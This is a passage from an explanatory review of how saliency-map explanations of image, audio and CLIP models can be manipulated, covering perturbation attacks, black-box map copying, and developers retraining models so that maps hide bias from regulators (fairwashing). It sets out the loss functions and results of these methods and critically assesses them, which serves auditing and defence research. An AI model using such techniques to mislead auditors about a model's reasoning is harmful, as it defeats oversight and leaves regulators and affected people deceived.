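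Curvature explains the fragility of gradient maps, but not of maps made from attention weights, the numbers a transformer uses to combine information from different patches of an image. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that the stability of attention maps depends on how evenly a layer has to spread its attention. A layer that can concentrate on a few patches can also switch to different ones, and a larger learning rate may make this worse.

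### Is the moved map wrong?

Ghorbani and colleagues show that the maps are fragile, but they defend the methods that produce them. The altered photograph is a different image, and its map correctly measures the network's local sensitivity at that image. In their view, the two maps differ because the network itself is fragile.

The truck example partly supports them. The map is calculated correctly, since a very small change in $c$ in the altered image does move the score more than three times as much as an equal change in $t$.

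But this holds only for very small changes. However bright or dark the cloud becomes, the score stays within 0.05 of 3. Someone who sees the bright cloud in the heatmap and concludes that the classifier recognised the truck by its cloud has mistaken local sensitivity for reliance, which is how much the prediction depends on the cloud being there. The new map is right about local sensitivity but badly wrong about reliance. The original map was nearly right about reliance only because $c$ happened to be at a peak.

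The cloud's large gradient and tiny effect are the reverse of saturation, described earlier.

An unchanged label doesn't guarantee unchanged reasoning, so the network may be using different evidence in the altered image. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers who call explanation methods unreliable tend to overlook this. The paper points out that with two possible labels, even a random process would give the same answer half the time.

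Ju and colleagues tested the idea on text, with a model whose evidence they could observe directly. One part of the model selects about 20 per cent of the words in a film review, and another part uses only those words to judge whether the review is positive. They replaced some words with near-synonyms, looking for versions that kept the predicted label but changed the selection as much as possible. When they altered up to 10 per cent of the words, 32 per cent of the reviews had a version in which the model selected none of the same words. When they altered up to 20 per cent, 51 per cent did. In those cases, an explanation that stayed the same would have been unfaithful to the model.

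An image classifier has no such selection step, and replacing words is a coarser change than adjusting pixels by 2 or 8 steps out of 255. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the truck classifier began to use the cloud. Ghorbani and colleagues don't report what happens to the label "trailer truck" when the cloud is removed from the altered photograph, so their result fits either account. The stricter attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, which holds all the class probabilities nearly constant, constrains the network's output but not how the network computes it.

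### Testing reliance by removal

The table for the truck example already contains a removal test. Someone takes a region out of the image and measures how much the prediction changes:

$$\text{drop}(R) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } R)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the predicted label $y$, and $R$ is the region. If the probability of "trailer truck" stays about the same when the cloud is removed but drops sharply when the truck is removed, the classifier relied on the truck, regardless of what the heatmap highlights.

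In the example, removing the cloud meant setting $c$ to 0. Removing part of a photograph is harder because a convolutional network needs a value at every pixel. The tester has to fill the region with something else, such as black, grey, noise or a blurred copy of the region. The resulting image is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may react to the fill as well as to the missing content. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that when accuracy falls after a removal, it is unclear whether the cause is the lost information or the unnatural image.

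Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how serious this is. When they blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs, the predictions of a ResNet-50 shifted towards a few classes unrelated to the photographs, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". This suggests that the model was classifying the pattern of black squares. The label often changed even when they blacked out the least important squares first. By the time they had covered a quarter of the image, most of the new labels were unrelated to its content.

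This could easily mislead an auditor who blacked out the cloud. If the label changed from "trailer truck" to "crossword puzzle", the classifier would appear to have relied on the cloud, and the removal test would seem to confirm the manipulated map.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether removing image regions can distinguish a good explanation from a bad one. They used LIME, which scores regions by switching them on and off, and removed the highest-ranked regions from images given to a ResNet-50. They compared rankings from the ResNet-50's own explanation, the explanations of two other networks, and a random ranking. The ResNet-50's label changed at roughly the same rate with all four.

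A tester can avoid this problem with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a set. The tester can leave some patches out without putting anything in their place, which isn't possible with a convolutional network. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer usually kept its original label, even with large parts of the image gone. Removing the patches that its own LIME explanation ranked as most important changed the label faster than removing those ranked highest by the other three explanations.

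Retraining is another remedy. The 2018 benchmark removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every image, retrains the network on the damaged images, and measures its accuracy. The retrained network is tested on images like those it was trained on, but it is a different network from the one under examination. Its accuracy shows whether the remaining pixels contain enough information to identify the class, not whether the original network relied on the missing ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes that the procedure evaluates the new weights in place of the old. The procedure also produces an average over a whole data set, so it does not help with a single photograph of a truck.

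Retraining has its own problem, because the retrained network can learn to recognise a class from the shape of the removed area, according to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024). If the missing pixels form the outline of a truck, the network can still recognise the truck from the shape of the hole. Other researchers have tried to prevent this by filling the gap with a noisy blend that hides its edges.

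The choice of filling affects the result in every version of the test. Ju and colleagues compared three explanation methods for text and found that they could make any of them come out best by changing how they removed the words. Deleting words favoured a method that itself deletes words, while replacing them with likely alternatives favoured a method that makes such replacements. They conclude that a removal test is itself an explanation method, and that comparing a map with it measures only whether the two agree. Sarpong and Commey treat the meaning of "absent" as one of the choices every such method has to make. Setting a pixel to a fixed value, drawing it from other images, and predicting it from the rest of the picture are three different definitions. The last two give the same answer in general only if the pixels are independent, which is not true of photographs.

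A classifier can also rely on redundant features that each look unimportant when tested alone. If either the wheels or the cab is enough for it to recognise a truck, removing only one of them doesn't change the label.

Still, removing a region comes closer than a gradient to showing what most readers of a heatmap want to know, because it tests how a visible change to the region affects the prediction. If the label stays "trailer truck" with several different fillings, that is good evidence that it did not depend on the cloud. A change of label is harder to interpret, since the filling itself may have caused it.

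### Changing the scores without changing the probabilities

So far the score has stood in for the classifier's decision. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the two can come apart completely. Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{S_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}$$

Suppose someone adds the same function $r(x)$ to the score of every class. This multiplies each exponential in the formula by $e^{r(x)}$, which cancels, so the probabilities and the label stay the same for every image. But the gradient of each score changes by $\nabla r(x)$, and $r$ can be any function. They can therefore give a map computed from the score any appearance without changing any prediction.

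Suppose we add a second class, "car", to the truck example and give it the score $t + 0.05\sin(200c)$, so that both classes have the same ripple. At $t = 1$ the difference between the scores is exactly 2. The probability of "truck" is then 88 per cent whatever the cloud looks like, so the cloud has no influence on the decision. The gradient map for "truck" still puts 77 per cent of the importance on the cloud after the brightening.

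This weakens the defence that the map correctly measures sensitivity, because the map measures the sensitivity of a raw score, and only differences between scores affect the prediction.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried this on a real network, VGG19. They summed the activity in the top-left cell of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every class score. Adding the same amount to every score cannot change the probabilities, so the predictions stay the same for every image. Grad-CAM maps computed from the raw scores moved to the top-left corner, whether the object was a football, a maze or a dog, while maps computed from the probabilities stayed where they were. Lerma and Lucas show only a few examples. They also point out that further training would not remove the added connection, because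 the connection has no effect on the error that training reduces.

Using the gradients of the probabilities would stop this trick, but it has drawbacks. A probability can rise just because the scores of other classes have fallen. When the classifier is very confident, the gradients of its loss are close to zero, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can easily obscure them. This method also doesn't stop a ripple in only one class's score. If the "car" score were $t$, for example, a map based on the probability of "truck" would put 83 per cent of the importance on the brightened cloud.

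The argument also applies to removal tests. If $5c$ were added to every score, deleting the cloud would lower the "truck" score by about 4, more than the 3 points lost by deleting the truck. The probabilities would be the same as without the addition. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy after a removal rather than the change in the raw score.

If gradients can be arbitrary, we need to explain why those of ordinary networks often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also work as a rough model of what images of each class look like. A gradient would then highlight the pixels that make an image more or less typical of trucks, which is different from highlighting what distinguishes a truck from a car.

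To test this, they trained several versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. They strengthened this hidden model of the images in one version and weakened it in another. The strengthened version gave clearer maps that were better at picking out pixels the network could do without, while the weakened version gave the noisiest maps and did worst at picking out such pixels. Yet the weakened network still classified 74.9 per cent of the test images correctly, against 78.0 per cent for the ordinary one and 72.2 per cent for the one with the clearer maps. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training produces such a model.

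## How far can maps be steered, and on which methods and models?

In the truck attack, the attacker chose a region but could not control the map's appearance inside it. The method from Dombrowski and colleagues lets the attacker choose the whole map. In one of their examples, a slightly altered photograph of a dog gets the saliency map of a cat. In another, the map spells out "this explanation was manipulated".

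### Copying a whole map

The attack starts with a target map, $M^t$, and looks for an altered image $x'$ that makes this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \|M(x') - M^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|p(x') - p(x)\|^2$$

The first term is the difference between the altered image's map and the target. The second is the change in the network's output, where $p(x)$ is the list of all class probabilities. The number $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term.

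The loss has no term for the size of the perturbation. Dombrowski and colleagues checked the size afterwards by measuring how similar each altered image was to its original and by looking at the pairs.

The search replaces ReLU with softplus, as the truck attack does, but gradually sharpens the softplus. For most methods $\beta$ rises from 10 to 100, so the smooth network ends up close to the original ReLU network. This worked slightly better than keeping $\beta$ constant. Dombrowski and colleagues then computed the final maps with the original network.

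They tested the attack on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, with 100 images for each of six explanation methods: simple gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution. Pattern attribution is a form of backpropagation that multiplies the network's weights by patterns learned from training images. For each run, they drew two photographs at random, took the target map from one and altered the other. Most runs took 1,500 steps.

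The label stayed the same in every case, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. For all six methods, the new maps closely resembled their targets.

The test on random pairs is much better evidence than the truck photograph, because nobody could choose an easy case. But each target was a map that the same method had produced for a real photograph, so the test shows that one natural map can replace another, not how often a map can be moved onto a cloud. The map with the written sentence suggests that artificial targets also work, but it is a single example.

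Dombrowski and colleagues got comparable results on three other ImageNet networks (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121), though only for the simple gradient. For DenseNet-121 they had to use a sharper softplus, with $\beta$ rising from 30 to 300, because at lower values the smooth network's maps didn't look like the real network's. On CIFAR-10 they tested only layer-wise relevance propagation.

### Attacking without the weights

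Like the truck attack, this one requires the network's weights, though several later attacks need less access. Anyone can download the weights of a public model, but a company that sells predictions usually keeps its weights private.

*Focus-Shifting Attack* (Huang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) redirects saliency towards a region the attacker chooses without changing the prediction, according to *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026). It has the same aim as the truck attack but much weaker requirements, since Baniecki and Biecek count it among the attacks that need no access to the model. Babadi and Karimipour also mention 2023 work by Ajalloeian and colleagues that achieves similar effects with sparse perturbations, which alter only a few pixels.

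Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, copy whole maps without using gradients. Their attack, AttaXAI, submits images to the classifier and reads the class probabilities and saliency map returned for each one. It minimises the same kind of loss as Dombrowski and colleagues do, but finds by trial and error which changes reduce it.

At each step, AttaXAI makes $\lambda$ variants of the current image $x'$ by adding random noise of size $\sigma$. It computes the loss for each variant $z_k$ and combines the results into an estimate of the gradient:

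$$\nabla \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda}\mathcal{L}(z_k)\,(z_k - x')$$

Variants with a high loss get a large weight, so the sum points roughly in the direction that increases the loss, and the attack moves the image the opposite way. Because the attack compares the results for whole images and takes no derivatives of the network, it works directly on ReLU networks, without the softplus substitute.

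Vitrack Tamam and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries per image and tested 100 random pairs of images for each combination of network and explanation method. The predicted label never changed. The simple gradient was the easiest method to steer. On VGG-16 with ImageNet, guided backpropagation was about ten times as robust as the others, and it was also the hardest to steer on MobileNet. But on Inception-v3, guided backpropagation and the simple gradient were among the easiest to steer, so the paper's conclusion that guided backpropagation is the most robust method doesn't hold for every network.

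The quality of the copies is harder to judge. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the mean squared error between the maps and their targets was $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$ after 50,000 queries, which is a typical error of about 0.00003 per pixel. If each map was scaled to sum to one, that error is larger than the average pixel's score, which would be only about 0.00002 in a 224 by 224 image. The copies could still look good, since a few bright pixels dominate most maps, but we can't tell that from the error alone. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues observed that a smaller distance did not always make an attack more convincing, and they call for a better measure.

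Raising the number of queries from 10,000 to 50,000 cut the error on this network by about a third, but it also more than tripled the distance between the altered image and the original. Like the loss it is modelled on, AttaXAI's loss doesn't penalise changes to the image.

AttaXAI works only against a service that returns a saliency map with every answer, because the attacker has to compare that map with the target.

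Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, replace the search with a single step. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "dog", with "cat" as its second choice. The attacker takes the cat picture that the classifier is most confident about, computes its saliency map, and selects the pixel values with the highest positive scores. At those positions only, the attacker blends a little of the cat picture into the dog picture:

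$$\hat{x}_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar{x}_i$$

Here $x_i$ comes from the dog picture and $\bar{x}_i$ from the cat picture. With $\alpha = 0.03$, no value can change by more than 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is about the same limit as in the truck attack. The attacker needs the model's predictions and explanations, plus pictures from the second-choice class.

Pesce and colleagues compared the attack with random noise on two ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They added up the absolute differences between the old and new maps and divided by the total of the old map. With $\alpha = 0.03$ and the top 20 per cent of the cat picture's positive scores, simple gradient maps changed by this much:

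| Model | Attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 58% | 30% |
| ResNet-18 | 56% | 46% |

The attack clearly outperformed noise on the transformer, but only modestly on ResNet-18. With DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several reference inputs, noise sometimes changed ResNet-18's maps more than the attack did. For example, when the attack used the top 5 per cent of scores, it changed the maps by 27 per cent, while noise changed them by 29 per cent.

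*EXIAA* has low requirements, but the attacker doesn't choose where the importance goes, so it belongs with the scrambling attacks. It shows that someone with little access can spoil a map, but it doesn't show that they can move the importance to a chosen region, such as a cloud.

### Naming the target in words

In Babadi and Karimipour's X-Shift attack, the attacker specifies the target with a word. For a photograph labelled "bench", the attacker might choose "ground".

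This is possible because X-Shift attacks CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. CLIP converts a picture and a phrase into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar if the phrase describes the picture. To classify a photograph, CLIP picks the candidate label whose embedding is closest to the photograph's.

CLIP also computes an embedding for each square patch of the image. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, a 224 by 224 image is divided into a 7 by 7 grid. Comparing every patch with a word gives a heatmap on this grid of where the image best matches that word. One photograph can therefore have different maps for "bench" and "ground", and both are correct because each shows where the image matches a different word.

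Let $s_i$ be the similarity between patch $i$ and the attacker's word, and let $P$ be the number of patches. The main term of X-Shift's loss is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{top } K} s_i \;+\; \frac{a}{P-K}\sum_{i \notin \text{top } K} s_i$$

where $a$ is a weight. Minimising it makes the $K$ patches that already match "ground" best match it even better, and makes the rest match it less. The attacker chooses the word, but the image and the model determine which patches light up. In the bench example, Babadi and Karimipour give "ground" as the target and then describe the importance as having moved to the wall.

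X-Shift adds three further terms:

- The prediction term keeps the embedding of the whole image close to "bench", so that the label survives.
- The margin term pushes every patch to match "ground" better than any other word. It pulls against the part of the main term that makes most patches match "ground" less.
- The entropy term is supposed to concentrate the map on a few patches. As printed, minimising it would spread the map out, so there is a sign error in either the formula or its description.

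After each step, the algorithm keeps only the largest pixel changes and undoes the rest.

Each step of X-Shift uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, although Babadi and Karimipour write in their introduction that the attack needs no access to the model's parameters or architecture. They say later that the attacker has gradient information. An attacker would normally compute these gradients from a copy of the weights, which is easy for CLIP because its weights are public. X-Shift doesn't change the weights, but it needs much more access to the model than AttaXAI does.

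The attack was tested on three versions of CLIP with photographs from three collections. Its effect was measured by taking the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack and dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one. A value of 1 means that the top patches stayed the same, and 0 means that all of them changed. Values in between make the overlap look smaller than it is. If the two sets are the same size, a value of $v$ means that they share a fraction $2v/(1+v)$ of their patches, so a value of 0.5 means that they share two thirds.

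| Photographs | Overlap across the three models | Approximate share of top patches that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45 to 0.55 | 62% to 71% |
| MS-COCO | 0.56 to 0.61 | 71% to 76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.73 to 0.87 | 84% to 93% |

On average, most of the top patches stayed in place even on ImageNet, where the attack worked best. On Flickr30k, the maps hardly moved. The large shifts in the example images aren't typical.

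A low overlap would not prove that the map had reached its target either, because it only shows that different patches ranked highest. It is also unclear which map Babadi and Karimipour measured. They define the overlap for "a target concept", and elsewhere they use "target" for the attacker's word. If they mean the same here, the table compares two maps for "ground". Someone asking why the model chose "bench" would look at the map for "bench", which might have changed more or less than the one for "ground".

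The evidence that predictions stayed stable is also weaker than it looks, because a small change in probability doesn't guarantee that the label stayed the same. In the main test, no class probability changed by more than 0.004 on average. But Babadi and Karimipour also ran standard attacks that do change the label, and in that comparison the largest change in probability was between 0.0014 and 0.0061. They do report that X-Shift left labels unchanged in the same comparison, where it could change each pixel value by at most 4 on the 0 to 255 scale.

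Babadi and Karimipour also ran X-Shift without its main term, keeping the terms for the prediction and the margin. The maps changed more than under the full attack, with an overlap of 0.72 against 0.79, which casts doubt on whether the main term drives the attack. Babadi and Karimipour describe the change without the main term as negligible, which contradicts their own figures. The margin term also pulls patches towards the attacker's word, so it may have caused much of the change.

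### Heatmaps of sound

In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) tried X-Shift and two other attacks on networks that detect AI-generated music. The input to these networks is a spectrogram, a picture of a sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. A saliency map marks the moments and frequencies that influenced the network's classification.

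They used 100 recordings and two explanation methods, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. Their version of X-Shift targets a marked region of the spectrogram instead of a word, so it is very similar to the truck attack. A second attack is meant only to change the map, within a fixed bound. The third, which they designed, penalises any added sound loud enough for a listener to hear over the recording.

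To compare them, Kitłowski and colleagues gave each altered recording a score:

$$\left(1 - \frac{C + T}{2}\right) Q$$

$C$ measures how similar the old and new maps are across all their scores, and $T$ measures the similarity of the top scores only. $Q$ is the sound quality, from 0 to 1. If the label changed, the score is zero. The nine combinations of three models and three attacks were then ranked, with low ranks for those that changed the maps most easily.

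| Model | Type | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| SpecTTTra | Transformer designed for long stretches of music | 7.83 |
| VGGish | Convolutional network | 4.17 |
| AST | Transformer | 3.00 |

The results don't support a general rule about transformers. *EXIAA* found its transformer more vulnerable than ResNet-18, and Kitłowski and colleagues conclude that attention-based models are easier to steer than convolutional ones. But SpecTTTra, which resisted best, and AST, which was the most fragile, are both attention-based.

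X-Shift had the worst mean rank of the three attacks, at 5.83. The score doesn't measure how much importance reached the marked region, but an analysis of the maps suggests that X-Shift often failed to move it there. According to Kitłowski and colleagues, the attack mainly made the maps more alike, without moving them in a consistent direction.

Dense rock and electronic recordings were easier to attack than sparse classical ones, probably because a busy recording can hide more added sound.

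### Do attacks carry over to other methods and models?

An attacker may not know which explanation method an auditor will use. Rieger and Hansen (2020) tested whether this matters in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*. They altered 100 images so that guided backpropagation on VGG-16 would give a chosen target map, then explained the same images with layer-wise relevance propagation.

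Maps from the same method can look somewhat alike even when they come from unrelated photographs, so Rieger and Hansen measured how much more the map resembled the target after the attack than before. By this measure, the attack worked much worse on layer-wise relevance propagation than on guided backpropagation for most images. They note that Zhang and colleagues had already found in 2018 that transfer between methods was limited.

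An attack on one explanation method may affect closely related methods more than others. Baniecki and Biecek describe transfer attacks, which target one explanation method and also fool other gradient-based methods. For example, the simple gradient and integrated gradients both use derivatives of the class score, so a perturbation that disturbs one could easily disturb the other. Babadi and Karimipour show examples where altering images to change CLIP's own heatmaps also changed the maps from three other methods. But they also report that these three methods tend to give diffuse, unreliable maps for CLIP even on unaltered images, so the examples provide little evidence about transfer.

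Their figures for transfer between models are more informative. They altered images for one version of CLIP and measured the overlap of the top patches in all three:

| Images altered for | Tested on ViT-L/14 | Tested on ViT-B/16 | Tested on ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Perturbations made for ViT-L/14, the largest of the three models, transferred poorly. On ViT-B/32, they left about 92 per cent of the top patches unchanged (an overlap of 0.86). Perturbations made for ViT-B/32 had nearly the same effect on ViT-B/16 as on ViT-B/32 itself. Babadi and Karimipour don't compare their perturbations with noise of the same size, so some of the apparent transfer could be changes that any such noise would cause.

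An attacker can steer a map most reliably when they know the exact model and explanation method in advance, as they do when the model is published and the method is standard.

### Which combinations have evidence behind them?

| Source | What the attacker needs | What the attacker controls | Explanation methods | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Weights | A region, or only the amount of change | Simple gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | SqueezeNet, InceptionNet, a small CIFAR-10 network |
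| Dombrowski and colleagues | Weights | The whole map | Simple gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation, pattern attribution | VGG-16; also ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121 for the simple gradient |
| Vitrack Tamam and colleagues | Probabilities and maps for 50,000 queries | The whole map | Simple gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT | VGG-16, Inception-v3, MobileNet |
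| Pesce and colleagues | Predictions, maps and pictures of another class | Only the amount of change | Simple gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT SHAP | ResNet-18, ViT-B/16 |
| Babadi and Karimipour | Gradients | A target word | Similarity between patches and text | Three versions of CLIP |
| Kitłowski and colleagues | Gradients | A region, or only the amount of change | Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation | VGGish, AST, SpecTTTra |

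Grad-CAM is missing from the first two rows. Sarpong and Commey list it among the methods that Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues attacked, but neither group tested it. Results for pixel-level gradients don't automatically apply to Grad-CAM, because it stops at the last convolutional layer.

In the audio study, Kitłowski and colleagues changed Grad-CAM maps without changing the labels. For photographs, Baniecki and Biecek list a 2019 paper by Subramanya and colleagues that attacks Grad-CAM on VGG, ResNet and DenseNet by changing the image.

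## Can a model be trained so that its saliency maps mislead?

Most of the attacks described so far alter one image at a time. In model manipulation, the developer, who is often the party under audit, alters the model once, and this affects the saliency map for every image it processes afterwards.

*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes how a developer could do this. In its hypothetical example, the developer discovers that a model for predicting people's incomes is biased. Instead of fixing the bias, the developer retrains the model just enough to hide the bias from the explanation method. A regulator who checks the accuracy on fresh data will find nothing wrong, and the saliency maps will look fine too. To notice the change, the regulator would need the original model or the training data, which companies do not usually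 disclose.

Heo and colleagues built a small version of this case with census data. In the original network, layer-wise relevance propagation gave race and sex high importance scores. They fine-tuned the network to push those scores towards zero, and its accuracy stayed essentially the same.

An outsider who can only tamper with the training data has a much harder job. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, describes a Master's project that tried this approach. The attacker had to alter every batch of training data, and the attack failed if the victim used a different model of graphics card or a different batch order. A developer who also runs the explanation software has the easiest job, because they can return maps computed from some other model.

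### Training for labels and maps at once

Heo and colleagues start with a trained ImageNet network and continue training it on a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_C(w) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the usual classification error, and $\mathcal{L}_F$ measures how far the maps are from what the attacker wants. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

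They tried four versions of $\mathcal{L}_F$. Three of them, which they call passive fooling, make the maps uninformative. Location fooling pulls every map towards a fixed pattern, in this case a frame around the edge of the image, where there is rarely an object. Top-k fooling and centre-mass fooling have the same aims as the two scrambling attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues.

The fourth, active fooling, swaps the maps of two classes. Heo and colleagues combined photographs of African elephants and fire engines in two-by-two grids. They trained the network so that its map for "African elephant" resembled the original map for "firetruck", and vice versa. This is the closest to moving a map from a truck to a cloud, because the importance moves to another recognisable object.

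To score the results, they set a threshold for each aim and counted the images that passed it. For centre-mass fooling, the map's centre had to move by at least a tenth of the image's diagonal. For the swap, the new elephant map's Spearman correlation with the old fire engine map had to be at least 0.5 higher than its correlation with the old elephant map. They tested the passive aims on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and the swap on 200 new composites.

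| Aim | Method attacked | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Relevance propagation | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Top-k | Relevance propagation | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Centre of mass | Relevance propagation | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
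| Swap (elephant map) | Relevance propagation | 94.5% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| Swap (elephant map) | Grad-CAM | 1.0% | 76.0% | 4.0% |

The relevance propagation maps in this table are coarse maps computed at a late layer of the network. Heo and colleagues found these easier to manipulate than pixel-level maps.

Passive fooling worked on most images in all but one case. The swap was much less reliable. It nearly always worked for relevance propagation on VGG19 but hardly ever on DenseNet-121. Some DenseNet-121 maps did spread from the elephants to the fire engines, but not enough to pass the threshold. With Grad-CAM on VGG19, the swap worked in only one direction, moving the fire engine map to the elephants in 70 per cent of the composites.

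The manipulation reduced accuracy by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. A regulator who saw only the finished network would have no reason to suspect such a small loss.

Heo and colleagues report mixed results on whether fooling one explanation method also fools others, although they emphasise that it does. Location fooling aimed at Grad-CAM fooled relevance propagation in fewer than 6 per cent of images on every network. Location fooling aimed at relevance propagation fooled Grad-CAM in 0.8 per cent of images on VGG19 and about 40 per cent on the other two networks. Centre-mass fooling carried over better, and when aimed at relevance propagation it fooled Grad-CAM in 50 to 67 per cent of images.

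SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate, because the attacker has to control the gradient at all of the noisy copies of the image that SmoothGrad averages over. Training VGG19 to produce convincing false SmoothGrad maps lowered its top-5 accuracy by about 10 per cent. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right label is among the five highest-scoring classes.

The retraining might have changed the evidence the network uses, in which case the new maps could be accurate. Heo and colleagues checked this with a removal test on DenseNet-121 after top-k fooling of Grad-CAM. They disturbed parts of each image in the order of importance given by a saliency map and tracked how quickly the class score fell. When they followed the original network's map, the scores of the original and manipulated networks fell almost identically, so both networks seem to have relied on the same parts. When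 they followed the manipulated map, the scores fell more slowly than with a random order, which means the regions it highlighted mattered less than regions picked by chance.

### Why the predictions need not change

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) explains why this kind of manipulation is possible. An image with random pixel values almost always looks like static. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways, because neighbouring pixels tend to change together, so they fill only a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of possible images.

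Training and testing use only images on this surface, so they determine how the score changes from one real image to another, but not how it changes when an image moves off the surface. A gradient map includes both kinds of change. A developer can therefore choose the off-surface part of the gradient freely without changing any predictions on real images.

Another invented truck classifier makes this concrete. Let $t$ measure how much of a truck the image contains, let $b$ be the brightness of the cloud's sunlit top, and let $c$ be the brightness of its underside. Suppose that in every real image the underside is exactly half as bright as the top, so $c = 0.5b$. The original score for "truck" is $2t$, which ignores the cloud. The developer changes it to

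$$\tilde{S} = 2t + 10(c - 0.5b)$$

The expression in brackets is zero for every real image, so the scores of real images don't change. But the three derivatives are now 2 for $t$, −5 for $b$ and 10 for $c$. Their absolute values add up to 17, so the truck's share of the gradient map falls from 100 per cent to about 12 per cent (2/17).

| | Original score | Manipulated score |
|---|---|---|
| Real image ($t = 1$, $b = 0.8$, $c = 0.4$) | 2 | 2 |
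| Truck's share of the gradient map | 100% | 12% |
| Cloud's share of the gradient map | 0% | 88% |
| Score without the truck ($t = 0$) | 0 | 0 |
| Score without the whole cloud ($b = c = 0$) | 2 | 2 |
| Score without the cloud's underside ($c = 0$) | 2 | −2 |

Removing the whole cloud gives the right answer, because an image with no cloud still satisfies $c = 0.5b$. Removing only the underside produces an image that could not exist, and the score drops by 4, twice the drop from removing the truck. A removal test can therefore be as misleading as the map if it uses images that could not exist.

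Integrated gradients does not help here, although it worked against the ripple in the earlier example. With a black image as the baseline, it gives the truck 2 points, the top of the cloud −4 and the underside 4. The cloud's scores sum to zero, but many heatmaps show absolute values, and in those the cloud gets 80 per cent of the importance.

Computing the map from probabilities doesn't help either, although it defeats the trick that Lerma and Lucas used. The developer here changes only the "truck" score, so the probabilities do change as soon as a step leaves the surface.

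Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension $d$ in a space of $D$ pixel values. For any classifier and any target map $h^t$, there is another classifier that gives the same output on all the data and whose gradient map $\tilde{h}$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\tilde{h}_i(x) - h^t_i(x)\big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{d}{D}$$

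The proof scales both maps so that every value lies between -0.5 and 0.5. The new map matches the target exactly in the $D - d$ directions that lead off the surface, and the squared error is at most 1 in each of the other $d$ directions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values. If they varied in 30 independent ways, the average squared error would be at most 30/3,072, or about 0.01. Anders and colleagues prove similar results for gradient times input and for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

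That limit guarantees less when the target is small. A target map that is 0.5 on 4 per cent of the pixels and zero elsewhere has an average squared value of 0.01, so even a blank map would be within the limit. The theorem also shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that a particular network can represent it or that training will find it.

How closely the data keep to the surface also matters. Anders and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a bank's loan model that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds taxes paid as a third feature, which is always 0.4 times income, and then adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is always zero, so no decision changes, but gender's share of the gradient falls from 90 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. The example is oversimplified, as Anders and colleagues say, because with a factor of 1,000,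 if one applicant's taxes differed from the formula by just 0.01 on the model's scale, the score would move by 10, enough to decide the loan. Real data never fit a formula this exactly, so the developer would have to use a smaller factor, which would hide gender's influence less completely.

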